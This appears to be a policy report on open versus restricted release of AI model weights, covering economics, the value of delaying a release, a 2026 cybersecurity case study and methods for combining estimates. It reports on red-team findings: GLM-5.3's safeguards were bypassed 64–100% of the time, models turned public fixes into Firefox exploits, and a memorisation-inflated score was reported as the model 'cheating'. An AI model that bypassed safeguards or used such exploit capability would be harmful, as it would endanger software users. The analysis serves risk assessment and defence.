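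Laws that require openness can backfire too. Xu and colleagues' economic model has an established developer, a company that builds an app on its model, and a rival developer that arrives later. The app company gets better at using whichever model it starts with, so the established developer has a reason to charge little at first to keep it as a customer later. If the law requires full openness, switching to the rival may become so easy that the established developer stops trying to keep the app company and charges a high fee at once. The app company then builds less, and under some conditions this loss outweighs the later gain from easier switching. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". The trap can disappear if the app company's experience carries over to other models.

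### Who pays for the next model

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists lost revenue among the risks of open models, because people who can use a model for free may stop paying for closed ones, and developers may then invest less. Suppose a developer spends $500 million training a model and sells 400 trillion tokens at $3 per million. Computing costs $1 per million, so the developer makes $800 million, more than enough to recover the training cost. If it publishes the weights, another host can sell the same model for $1.10 per million. Even if the developer matches that price and keeps every customer, it makes only $40 million. To recover the $500 million, it would have to sell over 12 times as many tokens.

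Developers that keep their weights private may also lose revenue to imitators. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. The claims remain contested, but if they are true, open models are, as Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

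Taboga doubts that distillation can copy everything. A model that imitates another's answers doesn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. Distillation may therefore work better for short test questions than for long tasks.

Defenders of open release have three main replies to the argument about revenue. One is that developers can profit from complementary products, which customers buy along with a model. Lambert lists this among the reasons companies support open models, because a firm that sells cloud computing gains when the models that run on it are free. Taboga compares this with the 1990s, when free web-server software helped the internet grow and so increased demand for paid databases. Most customers also want a working service, which weights alone do not provide.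 Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it could not serve everyone. This reply works well for Alibaba or Amazon, which sell cloud computing, but much less well for a company that sells only models.

Another reply is that outsiders' work improves the developer's next model. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) built a statistical model of developers' choices from Hugging Face data. They estimated that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and concluded that developers expect most of the return later, when they learn from what others have built. But they inferred this return by assuming that developers choose the level of openness that benefits them most, and some of the gap could reflect prestige, government pressure or bad judgement instead.

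The last reply is that a government may pay for open models so that its companies and agencies do not depend on foreign suppliers. South Korea has chosen five organisations to build competitive domestic models, and Switzerland and the EU also fund open ones. Artzi suspects that state support explains part of what China's developers produce, but thinks the amount of support is probably impossible to estimate. Public money can replace lost sales, but taxpayers then pay for the models and the government gains influence over what developers build.

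Freely available model weights have not stopped investment so far. Nvidia's revenue rose to $82 billion in the quarter to April 2026, from $44 billion a year earlier, so companies were still buying AI chips heavily. But the strongest models are still restricted, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if every developer published its best model.

A developer can also reduce the loss by publishing its weights late. Nagle and Yue found that in early 2025 open models took 13 weeks on average to match the best closed model on the science test. Once an open model has caught up, the developer's customers already have a free alternative, so the developer loses less by publishing.

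### Slower innovation, or innovation in fewer places

Under restricted release, the developer's own staff can still work on the model's internals. They know the model well and have the chips to run large experiments. They also see how customers use the model and correct its output, which outsiders cannot easily learn. In some fields, they may progress faster than a scattered group of universities would.

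A company chooses projects that suit its business. Miller and colleagues report that outsiders have used open weights to improve models' Spanish and Chinese and to train medical models. A developer might never have done this work, and it has even less reason to pay for research that could embarrass it. So restricted release probably confines some innovation to a few firms and prevents some altogether. It affects ordinary products less, since many can be built with an API.

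Open release spreads out the work of adapting models more than the work of training them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models from independent developers rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers compress or adjust models that large companies trained. Lambert and Brand found that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Alibaba's Qwen family. If Alibaba stopped publishing, people could keep using the models they have, but they would need another company to train better ones.

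In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert expects a few firms to dominate the most advanced models, much as a few dominate cloud computing. He thinks open models will create more total value, but spread across many more companies.

### What people would have built anyway

To compare release options, developers need to estimate what people would have built under the other option. Suppose 1,000 companies build products on a newly published model. If 900 of them would have built much the same thing with Qwen or through the developer's API, the release added about 100 products, not 1,000. Developers should apply this reasoning to innovation as well as to marginal risk. If similar open models make the added risk of a release small, they probably make the added innovation small too.

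A new open model can still add something if people have reasons to avoid the existing ones. Lambert and Brand compared downloads of large models with a benchmark for models of similar size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached about 17 to 20 times the benchmark, while two strong Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, fell well below it. Some users may want an American supplier or a model that runs on fewer chips. Without gpt-oss, some might have paid for an API and others built nothing.

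Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of a release by comparing places or groups. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) counts new firms in small areas of Chinese cities before and after ChatGPT's release, and compares areas that had many earlier AI patents with areas that had few. New firms are a better measure of innovation than downloads, and the comparison helps separate ChatGPT's effect from general changes in the economy. The study can't show how many firms people would have started if OpenAI had published the weights.

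Developers rarely publish the data that such studies need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies averaged only 15% for disclosing their models' downstream impact in the 2024 transparency index. A developer planning a staged release could collect better evidence itself. If 200 companies applied for early access to the weights, it could give them to 100 chosen at random, leave the others with the API for six months, and then compare what the two groups built. The result would apply only to companies like the applicants, and six months may be too short for the most ambitious projects.

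## Timing: what waiting buys when a release cannot be undone

A six-month trial like that delays the benefits of open weights for everyone else. It can still be worth running, because a developer can open a restricted model later but can't recall one it has published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, calls open-weight releases "one-directional". If a developer discovers after publication that a model is unacceptably dangerous, the only response the framework offers is to pass the problem on to the wider community of companies and defenders.

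### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to account for this kind of asymmetry. Arrow and Fisher were considering natural areas. A government that floods a valley for a dam can't restore it, but one that preserves the valley this year can still build the dam next year, when it may know more. Preserving the valley therefore has an extra value, called option value, which a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

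Suppose a developer looks two periods ahead. Releasing the model's weights openly would bring benefits of 10 in each period, but there is a 15% chance that the model will prove harmful, in which case publishing it would cause harm of 100. Publishing now therefore brings benefits of 20 and an expected harm of 15, for a net value of 5. Never publishing has a value of 0, so a developer who considered only these two options would publish.

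Suppose the developer could learn for certain whether the model is harmful by waiting one period. It would give up the first period's benefit of 10, half the possible total. In the second period, it would publish only if the model is safe, which has a probability of 85%, and would then gain 10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, more than publishing now.

Real tests miss some harmful cases. If the wait reveals only half of them, there is a 7.5% chance that the developer publishes a harmful model anyway, gaining 10 and losing 100. This lowers the value of waiting by 6.75, from 8.5 to 1.75. In general, waiting is worth 8.5 minus 13.5 times the share of harmful cases that the developer misses.

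| Share of harmful cases the wait reveals | Value of waiting, then publishing if nothing bad turns up | Value of publishing now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.5 | 5 |
| 74% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 5 |
| 0% | −5 | 5 |

With these numbers, waiting is better than releasing immediately only if the developer discovers more than about 74% of harmful cases in the meantime. A developer that waits and learns nothing loses a period's benefits.

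Waiting can also be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing, as long as other people use the time to protect themselves. They would have to cut the damage from 100 to about 33 for waiting to match publishing now. Smaller improvements can be enough together. If the wait reveals half of the harmful cases and other people's precautions halve the damage, waiting is worth 5.5.

The example overstates the loss from waiting by assuming that the public gets nothing in the meantime. A developer can sell access through an API while it waits. If that access were worth 4 a period, the loss from the delay would be 6 instead of 10.

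### When a rival releases anyway

Suppose that a rival will publish an equally capable model at the start of the second period, whatever the developer does. If models like this are harmful, the damage then happens even if the developer waits and discovers the danger. For society as a whole, waiting is worth −5 (10 in benefits minus an expected harm of 15), while publishing now is still worth 5. If the rival might not publish, and the developer's tests are perfect, waiting is better as long as the rival's chance of publishing is below about 26%. This threshold is the same as the one for missed cases because both lead to the release of a harmful model.

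Developers often use a version of this argument to justify publishing first, but it leaves out the defenders. If defenders can cut the damage by more than two-thirds during the delay, waiting is better even when the rival is certain to publish. The developer's choice may also affect the rival, who can build on published weights and may feel less need to hurry if the developer waits.

Once a rival is on its way, the value of a delay depends almost entirely on how defenders use it. In cybersecurity, defenders have a head start between a capability's first restricted release and its appearance in an open-weight model, as they did in 2026.

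### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, it gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up and wanted defenders to have these capabilities before criminals did.

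Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A vulnerability stays dangerous until someone fixes it, so the number of fixes is a better measure of what they achieved. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, and Mythos Preview had identified 271 of them, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026). Google fixed 1,072 bugs in two versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. The two companies' counts cover different periods, so they don't show which browser benefited more.

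### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

On 14 August Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, announced GLM-5.3. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners could use the model at first, in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5.

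According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Zhipu had also tried the model on real software and reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. The model did worse than Western models on other security tests.

After the two weeks, Zhipu published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best available.

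Zhipu thought the lasting restrictions were the problem. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, rather than controlled by a few closed-model companies. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Its critics replied that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download the model.

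*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* presents this as a good example of a staged release. It says that security partners evaluated the model first, access then widened, and Zhipu published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Since Zhipu co-wrote the framework, this is the company's account of its own conduct. Zhipu announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that it expected to publish more or less regardless of what its partners found. Two weeks may be enough to run tests, but few software projects could fix dozens of serious flaws and get the fixes to users in that time.

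*GLM-5.3*, Zhipu's page for the model, reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. During that training, its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", even though Zhipu had deliberately given it practice at cyber tasks. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of building exploits. Unexpected gains like these complicate any plan to delay a release.

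Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, anyone with enough skill and computing power could have trained the model in much the same way, and Zhipu could not have stopped them. Publishing weights therefore also releases abilities that later training may bring out. Worst-case testing can miss these abilities, and a short wait helps little because better training methods may take months to appear.

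### What outside testers found

The main public evaluations of GLM-5.3 by outsiders appeared about three to nine weeks after Zhipu published the weights. They were useful to defenders and to developers deciding about later models, but they came too late to inform Zhipu's decision to release this one.

Fasano and colleagues note that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in an assessment published on 17 September, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Their own analysis followed on 29 September. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, though it could also help defenders.

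Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that restricted models are safer. The safeguard comparison also matters less than it seems, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent body, noted this ability when it assessed GLM-5.2.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that required many steps, each depending on earlier ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

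In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers reviewed. A model that has memorised the original code can spot the changes, so a high score may be a poor measure of its ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorised code in this way.

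Epoch AI's experiment was closer to a real attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes imitating an unsophisticated attacker with little money. GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, well enough to read files from a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project, including preparation, cost more than $100,000. Similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

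The model relied on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Giving defenders a head start can therefore also help attackers, because defenders who fix more flaws publish more fixes for attackers to study. Chmura had expected in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched vulnerabilities. Users remain exposed until the fix is installed on their computers, so Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready and delivering them faster. They also reported a previously unknown flaw that the model had used, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

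### How long the head start was

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open and closed models by finding which older closed models the newest open ones could match. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from the previous November and cost less, at about $46 a run compared with $85. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has only a few of them, and notes that nobody was defending the simulated networks.

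AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the two models have comparable abilities, that was the length of the head start. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, longer than the four months it had found for general ability.

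| Basis of the estimate | Open models behind by |
|---|---|
| AISI, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3's weights | Just under 5 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch AI used different methods, so the gap may not have grown between July and October. Its size also depends on what counts as catching up, because an open model may be able to build an exploit months before it can do so as reliably as the closed model did. Irregular first saw results like GLM-5.3's in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, which implies a lag of about eight months.

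A developer planning a restricted release can reasonably assume that defenders will have four to seven months. Many will have less, because they have to get access to a strong model, find flaws, check them, write fixes and persuade people to install them.

### The October vulnerabilities

The programming language PHP is an example of how quickly the time gained by waiting passes. It runs on about 69% of the websites whose server-side language the survey company W3Techs can identify. The security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July, nearly four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a flaw that would let an attacker run code on a server. PHP's maintainers released fixes for this and a second critical flaw on 21 October, ten weeks after the report. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for almost eight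 weeks.

News of the flaws leaked before the release, and *PHP2Shell* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that emergency fixes were on the way for two flaws that each scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) describes website operators panicking and shutting down servers because they knew about the danger but did not yet have the fix. PHP's maintainers brought the release of the fixes forward by a day. GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, disclosed critical vulnerabilities at about the same time, and people began to call the month "Black October".

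According to Silcock, the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had known about one of the flaws since a 2024 audit but had set it aside, partly because nobody could work out how to turn it into a real attack. AI models are good at working out such attacks, so projects may now have to revisit old warnings that once seemed theoretical.

The Foundation had 11 contracted developers at the end of 2025. Since July it had reviewed more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. People made the decisions and worked on every patch, according to EconoTimes. A longer head start would be of limited use to a project like this without more staff, whereas Firefox and Chrome have far larger organisations behind them.

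### The role of open weights in October

Researchers used closed models to find the PHP flaws. The Israeli-American company Wiz also found them, and Silcock names Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the other model involved. Calif's first report came three days before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, so the discovery can't have depended on that model.

It is much harder to establish whether attackers used open weights afterwards. From late August, anyone could have used GLM-5.3 to search for the same flaws. On 17 October, four days before the official disclosure, Amazon Web Services saw someone try to exploit one of them on a decoy server. The company could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Silcock cites a security firm's report of attacks before the fix came out, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen none when it issued its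 alert on 21 October.

A campaign against Palo Alto Networks firewalls later that month raises the same difficulty. The security company Dream found that the attackers had taken control of 25 servers and had AI tools in their own infrastructure, but it had no direct evidence that they had used those tools to create the exploit.

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that an attacker could use an open-weight model successfully at moderate cost, but not that anyone has. Better evidence may never appear, because someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no records with Zhipu. The lack of confirmed attacks is therefore only weak evidence that the release was harmless. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities is an equally poor measure of harm, because many became public when defenders found and fixed them.

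It is also unclear how much Zhipu could have prevented by withholding the weights. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 in July, and NIST reported that it outperformed GLM-5.2 in preliminary tests by AISI and CAISI. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot also planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, and Ament and colleagues thought, based on early scores, that it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. If Zhipu had withheld GLM-5.3 and Moonshot had kept to its plans, defenders would have gained only about ten weeks, but PHP's maintainers finished their repairs within that period.

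### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

In early October, before the wave of disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He expected more cyberattacks, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability and little had visibly changed in the month after its release.

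He was responding to alarming predictions. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", and Anthropic had warned that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

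Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his claim but admitted he was nervous about it. He now thought the word "fine" suited people who already expected a difficult period but was too mild for everyone else. Software companies would have to change how they work, at considerable expense. He also gave more credit to AI safety writers who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe.

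Lambert's comparison had a weakness even before the October disclosures, because GLM-5.3 appeared after defenders had worked with Mythos Preview for almost five months. An open release of Mythos in April would have come when Firefox had 271 more bugs and Glasswing's participants had yet to find thousands of other vulnerabilities. The quiet September that Lambert observed is consistent both with such models never having been very dangerous and with the head start having worked. The warnings are no easier to check, since none of them specified how much damage would count as a disaster.

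The security researcher Joshua Saxe reached a position close to Lambert's by a different argument. In July, Saxe (2026) argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders have natural advantages because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can use AI to check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already break into most organisations without AI, so defenders have more to gain from it. Saxe would therefore make the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He expects serious attackers to avoid these models because the companies that run them would notice and block the attacks.

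The late start on auditing PHP supports this. If more people had been able to use Mythos Preview in April, someone might have audited PHP months earlier. Wider access would also have given more attackers a chance to evade the monitoring, but a developer can close an account, whereas flaws remain in place if nobody looks for them.

Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, but his case for this is less convincing on safety grounds. He accepts that attackers would gain more capability they could use unobserved, but he considers it a greater danger for Western companies to run Chinese models on their servers. That argument concerns whose models people depend on. In another essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe warned that privately run AI agents could transform cybercrime. His reasons for allowing unrestricted defensive use of closed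 models are therefore also reasons to worry about open ones.

A commentary in Lawfare calls efforts to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on strengthening their defences. In the two-period example, this amounts to assuming that a rival is certain to publish. Even then, a delay could be worthwhile, because governments and companies need time to strengthen their defences. The argument is much stronger against permanent restriction than against a delay of a few months.

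### Choosing the most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines' rule for such delays is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and to widen access only when new evidence justifies it. The steps might include a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. A model that is too risky to publish today may become safe enough as defences improve, so holding it back is not a permanent decision.

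The company recognises that people build defences by working with capable models, but that every increase in access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It adds that the steps must be quick, because what defenders learn from one model soon goes out of date.

The rule is sensible but doesn't specify what the evidence has to show. In the two-period example, publishing at once is worth 5 and never publishing is worth 0, so the evidence supports publishing at once if those are the only options. But if waiting one period would reveal every harmful case, waiting is worth 8.5 and is the better choice. A developer applying the rule should therefore compare each increase in access with waiting a little longer, as well as with keeping the model restricted permanently.

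A developer should also decide beforehand what the wait is for. Zhipu could have promised to publish GLM-5.3 once the affected projects had fixed the most serious flaws it had found, instead of after two weeks. Such a condition would need a deadline, because some projects no longer have maintainers and Moonshot was unlikely to wait.

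## Methods for combining the four estimates

After estimating how each option would affect safety, accessibility, transparency and innovation, a developer still has to use the estimates to choose an option. Five methods can help, and they differ mainly in how much the developer has to know, from a ranking of the options on each criterion to an estimate of how every option would turn out in many possible futures.

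An invented example shows where the methods agree and disagree. A developer compares three ways to release a model, using only safety and accessibility to keep the arithmetic short. One is a gated download, which lets approved organisations run their own copies while everyone else can still use the API.

| Option | Serious cyberattacks added per year | People who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
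| API | 10 | 2 million |
| Gated download | 16 | 3 million |
| Open weights | 40 | 5 million |

### Dominance

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The developer compares the options in pairs and drops any that another option dominates. It doesn't have to decide which criteria matter most or measure them in the same units. Suppose it had also considered an API that excludes some countries, adds 10 attacks and reaches 1.5 million people. The ordinary API adds no more than 10 attacks and reaches more than 1.5 million people, so the developer can drop the version with exclusions.

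None of the three options in the table dominates another, because each step towards openness adds both users and attacks. Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for the British government, warn that dominance is rare in practice. Checking for it is still worthwhile, because people overlook it. In the manual's example, a family choosing between seven toasters fails to notice that one is at least as good as another in every respect.

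A developer can also wrongly drop an option if its list of criteria is incomplete. Judged on the four goods, an API with a research programme for universities may dominate the same API without one, but the programme needs staff. Cost is not one of the four goods, so the developer has to add it as a criterion or check that it can afford both versions.

Dropped options may be worth keeping on file. Dodgson and colleagues would keep one if the estimates might be wrong or if the better option might become unavailable, as Fable 5 did for Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

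### Safety thresholds

A threshold is a minimum that an option must meet on one criterion before the developer considers the others. In release decisions, it is usually a limit on risk. The developer must choose the limit and be able to tell which options exceed it, but can wait to value accessibility or innovation until it knows which options are left.

This approach fits harms so serious that no available benefit could outweigh them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for rigorous cost-benefit analysis before anyone publishes weights, but treats it as settled that publishing a model that can create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. Many developers accept the general idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in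 *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise leaving a margin of safety below such limits because risk estimates are uncertain. They would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds soon than wait for better data.

Zhipu and Concordia AI designed a threshold scheme specifically for open weights in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026. It has four dimensions:

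| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what oversight | People can use it anywhere, with no central control |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users to well-funded teams | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without added safeguards | The developer must assume the most that a well-funded team could get from it through further training |
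| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover | Defenders can adapt and run the model too |

A model crosses the threshold when the combined danger from its environment, its likely attackers and its capabilities exceeds what society can absorb. Zhipu and Concordia AI would set lower capability limits for open-weight models, because some abilities that are tolerable in a hosted model are too dangerous in an open one. They also point out that attackers with different skills help each other. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for people who could not have removed them themselves.

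The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Level of risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have modified to remove safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage the release, for instance through vetted access or an API |
| Red | Over a red line for a danger such as biological weapons or cyberattacks | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

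The scheme takes its red lines from an earlier framework but adjusts them for open weights through a "holistic judgment" of the four dimensions. Two honest teams could therefore put the same model in different zones. The Seoul commitments set a stricter standard: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Societal resilience is especially hard to assess because published weights reach every country at once. A developer that judges resilience by the best-defended country will underestimate the danger to the others.

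Zhipu also has an interest in the result, because it would classify its own open-weight models under this scheme. The framework does not state which zone GLM-5.3 was in. But lower limits for open weights would constrain Zhipu more than its closed competitors, so the framework is not simply a defence of its business.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations propose a similar system of tiers, in which developers can release a model more openly if they demonstrate that it is safer. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeded the safety threshold but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it, and others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment without access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

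Their proposal has no numerical limits either, but it gives outsiders a larger role. Government AI safety institutes would lead work on thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as biology. Developers might have to present a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model to the evidence for them. This would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient zone, but it depends on institutes that have different priorities and, in some countries, uncertain futures.

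### What a threshold hides

Suppose the developer in the example accepts up to 30 added attacks a year, then chooses whichever option within that limit reaches the most people. It rejects open weights and chooses the gated download. This choice implies a rate of exchange between attacks and access, even though the developer doesn't appear to have weighed one against the other.

The developer chooses the gated download over the API, accepting six more attacks to reach a million more people, so it must value preventing one attack less than giving access to about 167,000 people. It also rejects open weights, giving up access for 2 million people to prevent 24 attacks, so it must value preventing one attack more than giving access to about 83,000 people. Someone who thought the right number was 50,000 could reasonably object to the limit of 30, but nobody has stated a rate for them to dispute.

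The implied rate also changes abruptly at the line. Below 30 attacks, additional attacks don't affect the choice, so the developer would prefer an option with 29 attacks to one with 10 if the first reached just one more person. An option with 31 attacks would fail even if it reached a billion people. The line is partly arbitrary unless something really changes at 30, for example because emergency services can't cope with more.

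Limits on a model's capabilities are even less transparent. Raman and colleagues point out that they can contain an unstated judgement about how much risk is tolerable. If a company refuses to publish any model that scores above 80% on a biology test, outsiders have to work out both how much danger that score represents and why the company accepts the danger of a slightly lower one.

A developer can fix much of this by publishing the options just above and below its cutoff, and the rate of trade-off between the estimates that those options imply. This also completes part of the work needed for weighted scoring.

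### Weighted scoring

In weighted scoring, the developer states its rates of exchange openly. It gives every option a score on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, and adds the results:

V(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(a)

Here a is an option, vᵢ(a) is its score on criterion i, wᵢ is that criterion's weight, and V(a) is the option's total score. The weights add up to 1. This weighted sum is the simplest form of multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options when there are several goals.

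Scores usually run from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best. In the example, open weights score 0 on safety and the API scores 100 because it prevents 30 more attacks. The gated download prevents 24 of those 30, so it scores 80. On accessibility, the API scores 0 and open weights score 100 because they reach 3 million more users. The gated download reaches 1 million of those 3 million, so it scores 33.

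These scores are right only if every extra user is worth the same. That may not be true if the first million users are hospitals and the last million already have a good alternative. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) describes a way to check. The developer looks for the number of users that is halfway in value between 2 million and 5 million. If people think that going from 2 to 3 million is worth as much as going from 3 to 5 million, the gated download should score 50 on accessibility instead of 33.

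Weights are easier to get wrong because many people would ask whether safety is more important than accessibility without specifying amounts, which Morton considers meaningless. Nobody can say in general whether money matters more than lives, but a government can decide how much to pay for a safety measure that would save ten lives. A swing weight measures how important it is to move from the worst option to the best on a criterion. In the example, people would compare preventing 30 attacks with giving access to 3 million more people.

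The weights can look odd as a result. The father in the toaster example cares most about even toasting, but the family gives it half the weight of price because, as his daughter points out, every toaster on the shortlist toasts well. Similarly, even people who care most about safety could give it a low weight in a release decision. If worst-case tests show that a small model adds almost no risk however the developer releases it, safety gives them little reason to choose one option over another.

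Dodgson and colleagues recommend setting the weights in a group. The members first agree which criterion has the most valuable swing and give it 100 points. Each member then privately writes down how many points every other criterion deserves. They reveal their answers and listen to the people with the highest and lowest numbers before a smaller group decides. If they still disagree, they can run the calculation with two sets of weights, since different weights sometimes lead to the same preferred option.

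Suppose the developer's group decides that giving access to 3 million more people is worth two-thirds as much as preventing 30 attacks. Safety then gets a weight of 0.6 and accessibility 0.4.

| Option | Safety score | Accessibility score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Gated download | 80 | 33 | 61 |
| Open weights | 0 | 100 | 40 |

The gated download scores highest by a narrow margin, and a slightly higher weight on safety would put the API ahead. The gated download stays ahead for any safety weight between about 0.45 and 0.63. The limit of 30 attacks led to the same choice, so the developer was implicitly using a weight in that range.

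Adding scores is valid only if people's preferences on one criterion do not depend on the levels of the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory behind this condition in 1976. Morton's example is a house buyer who wants either a park or a swimming pool nearby. If there is already a park, the pool is worth much less, so the buyer can't give it a fixed number of points. Transparency and accessibility may interact similarly. The right to inspect a model's weights is worth little to researchers unless they can afford to run the model.

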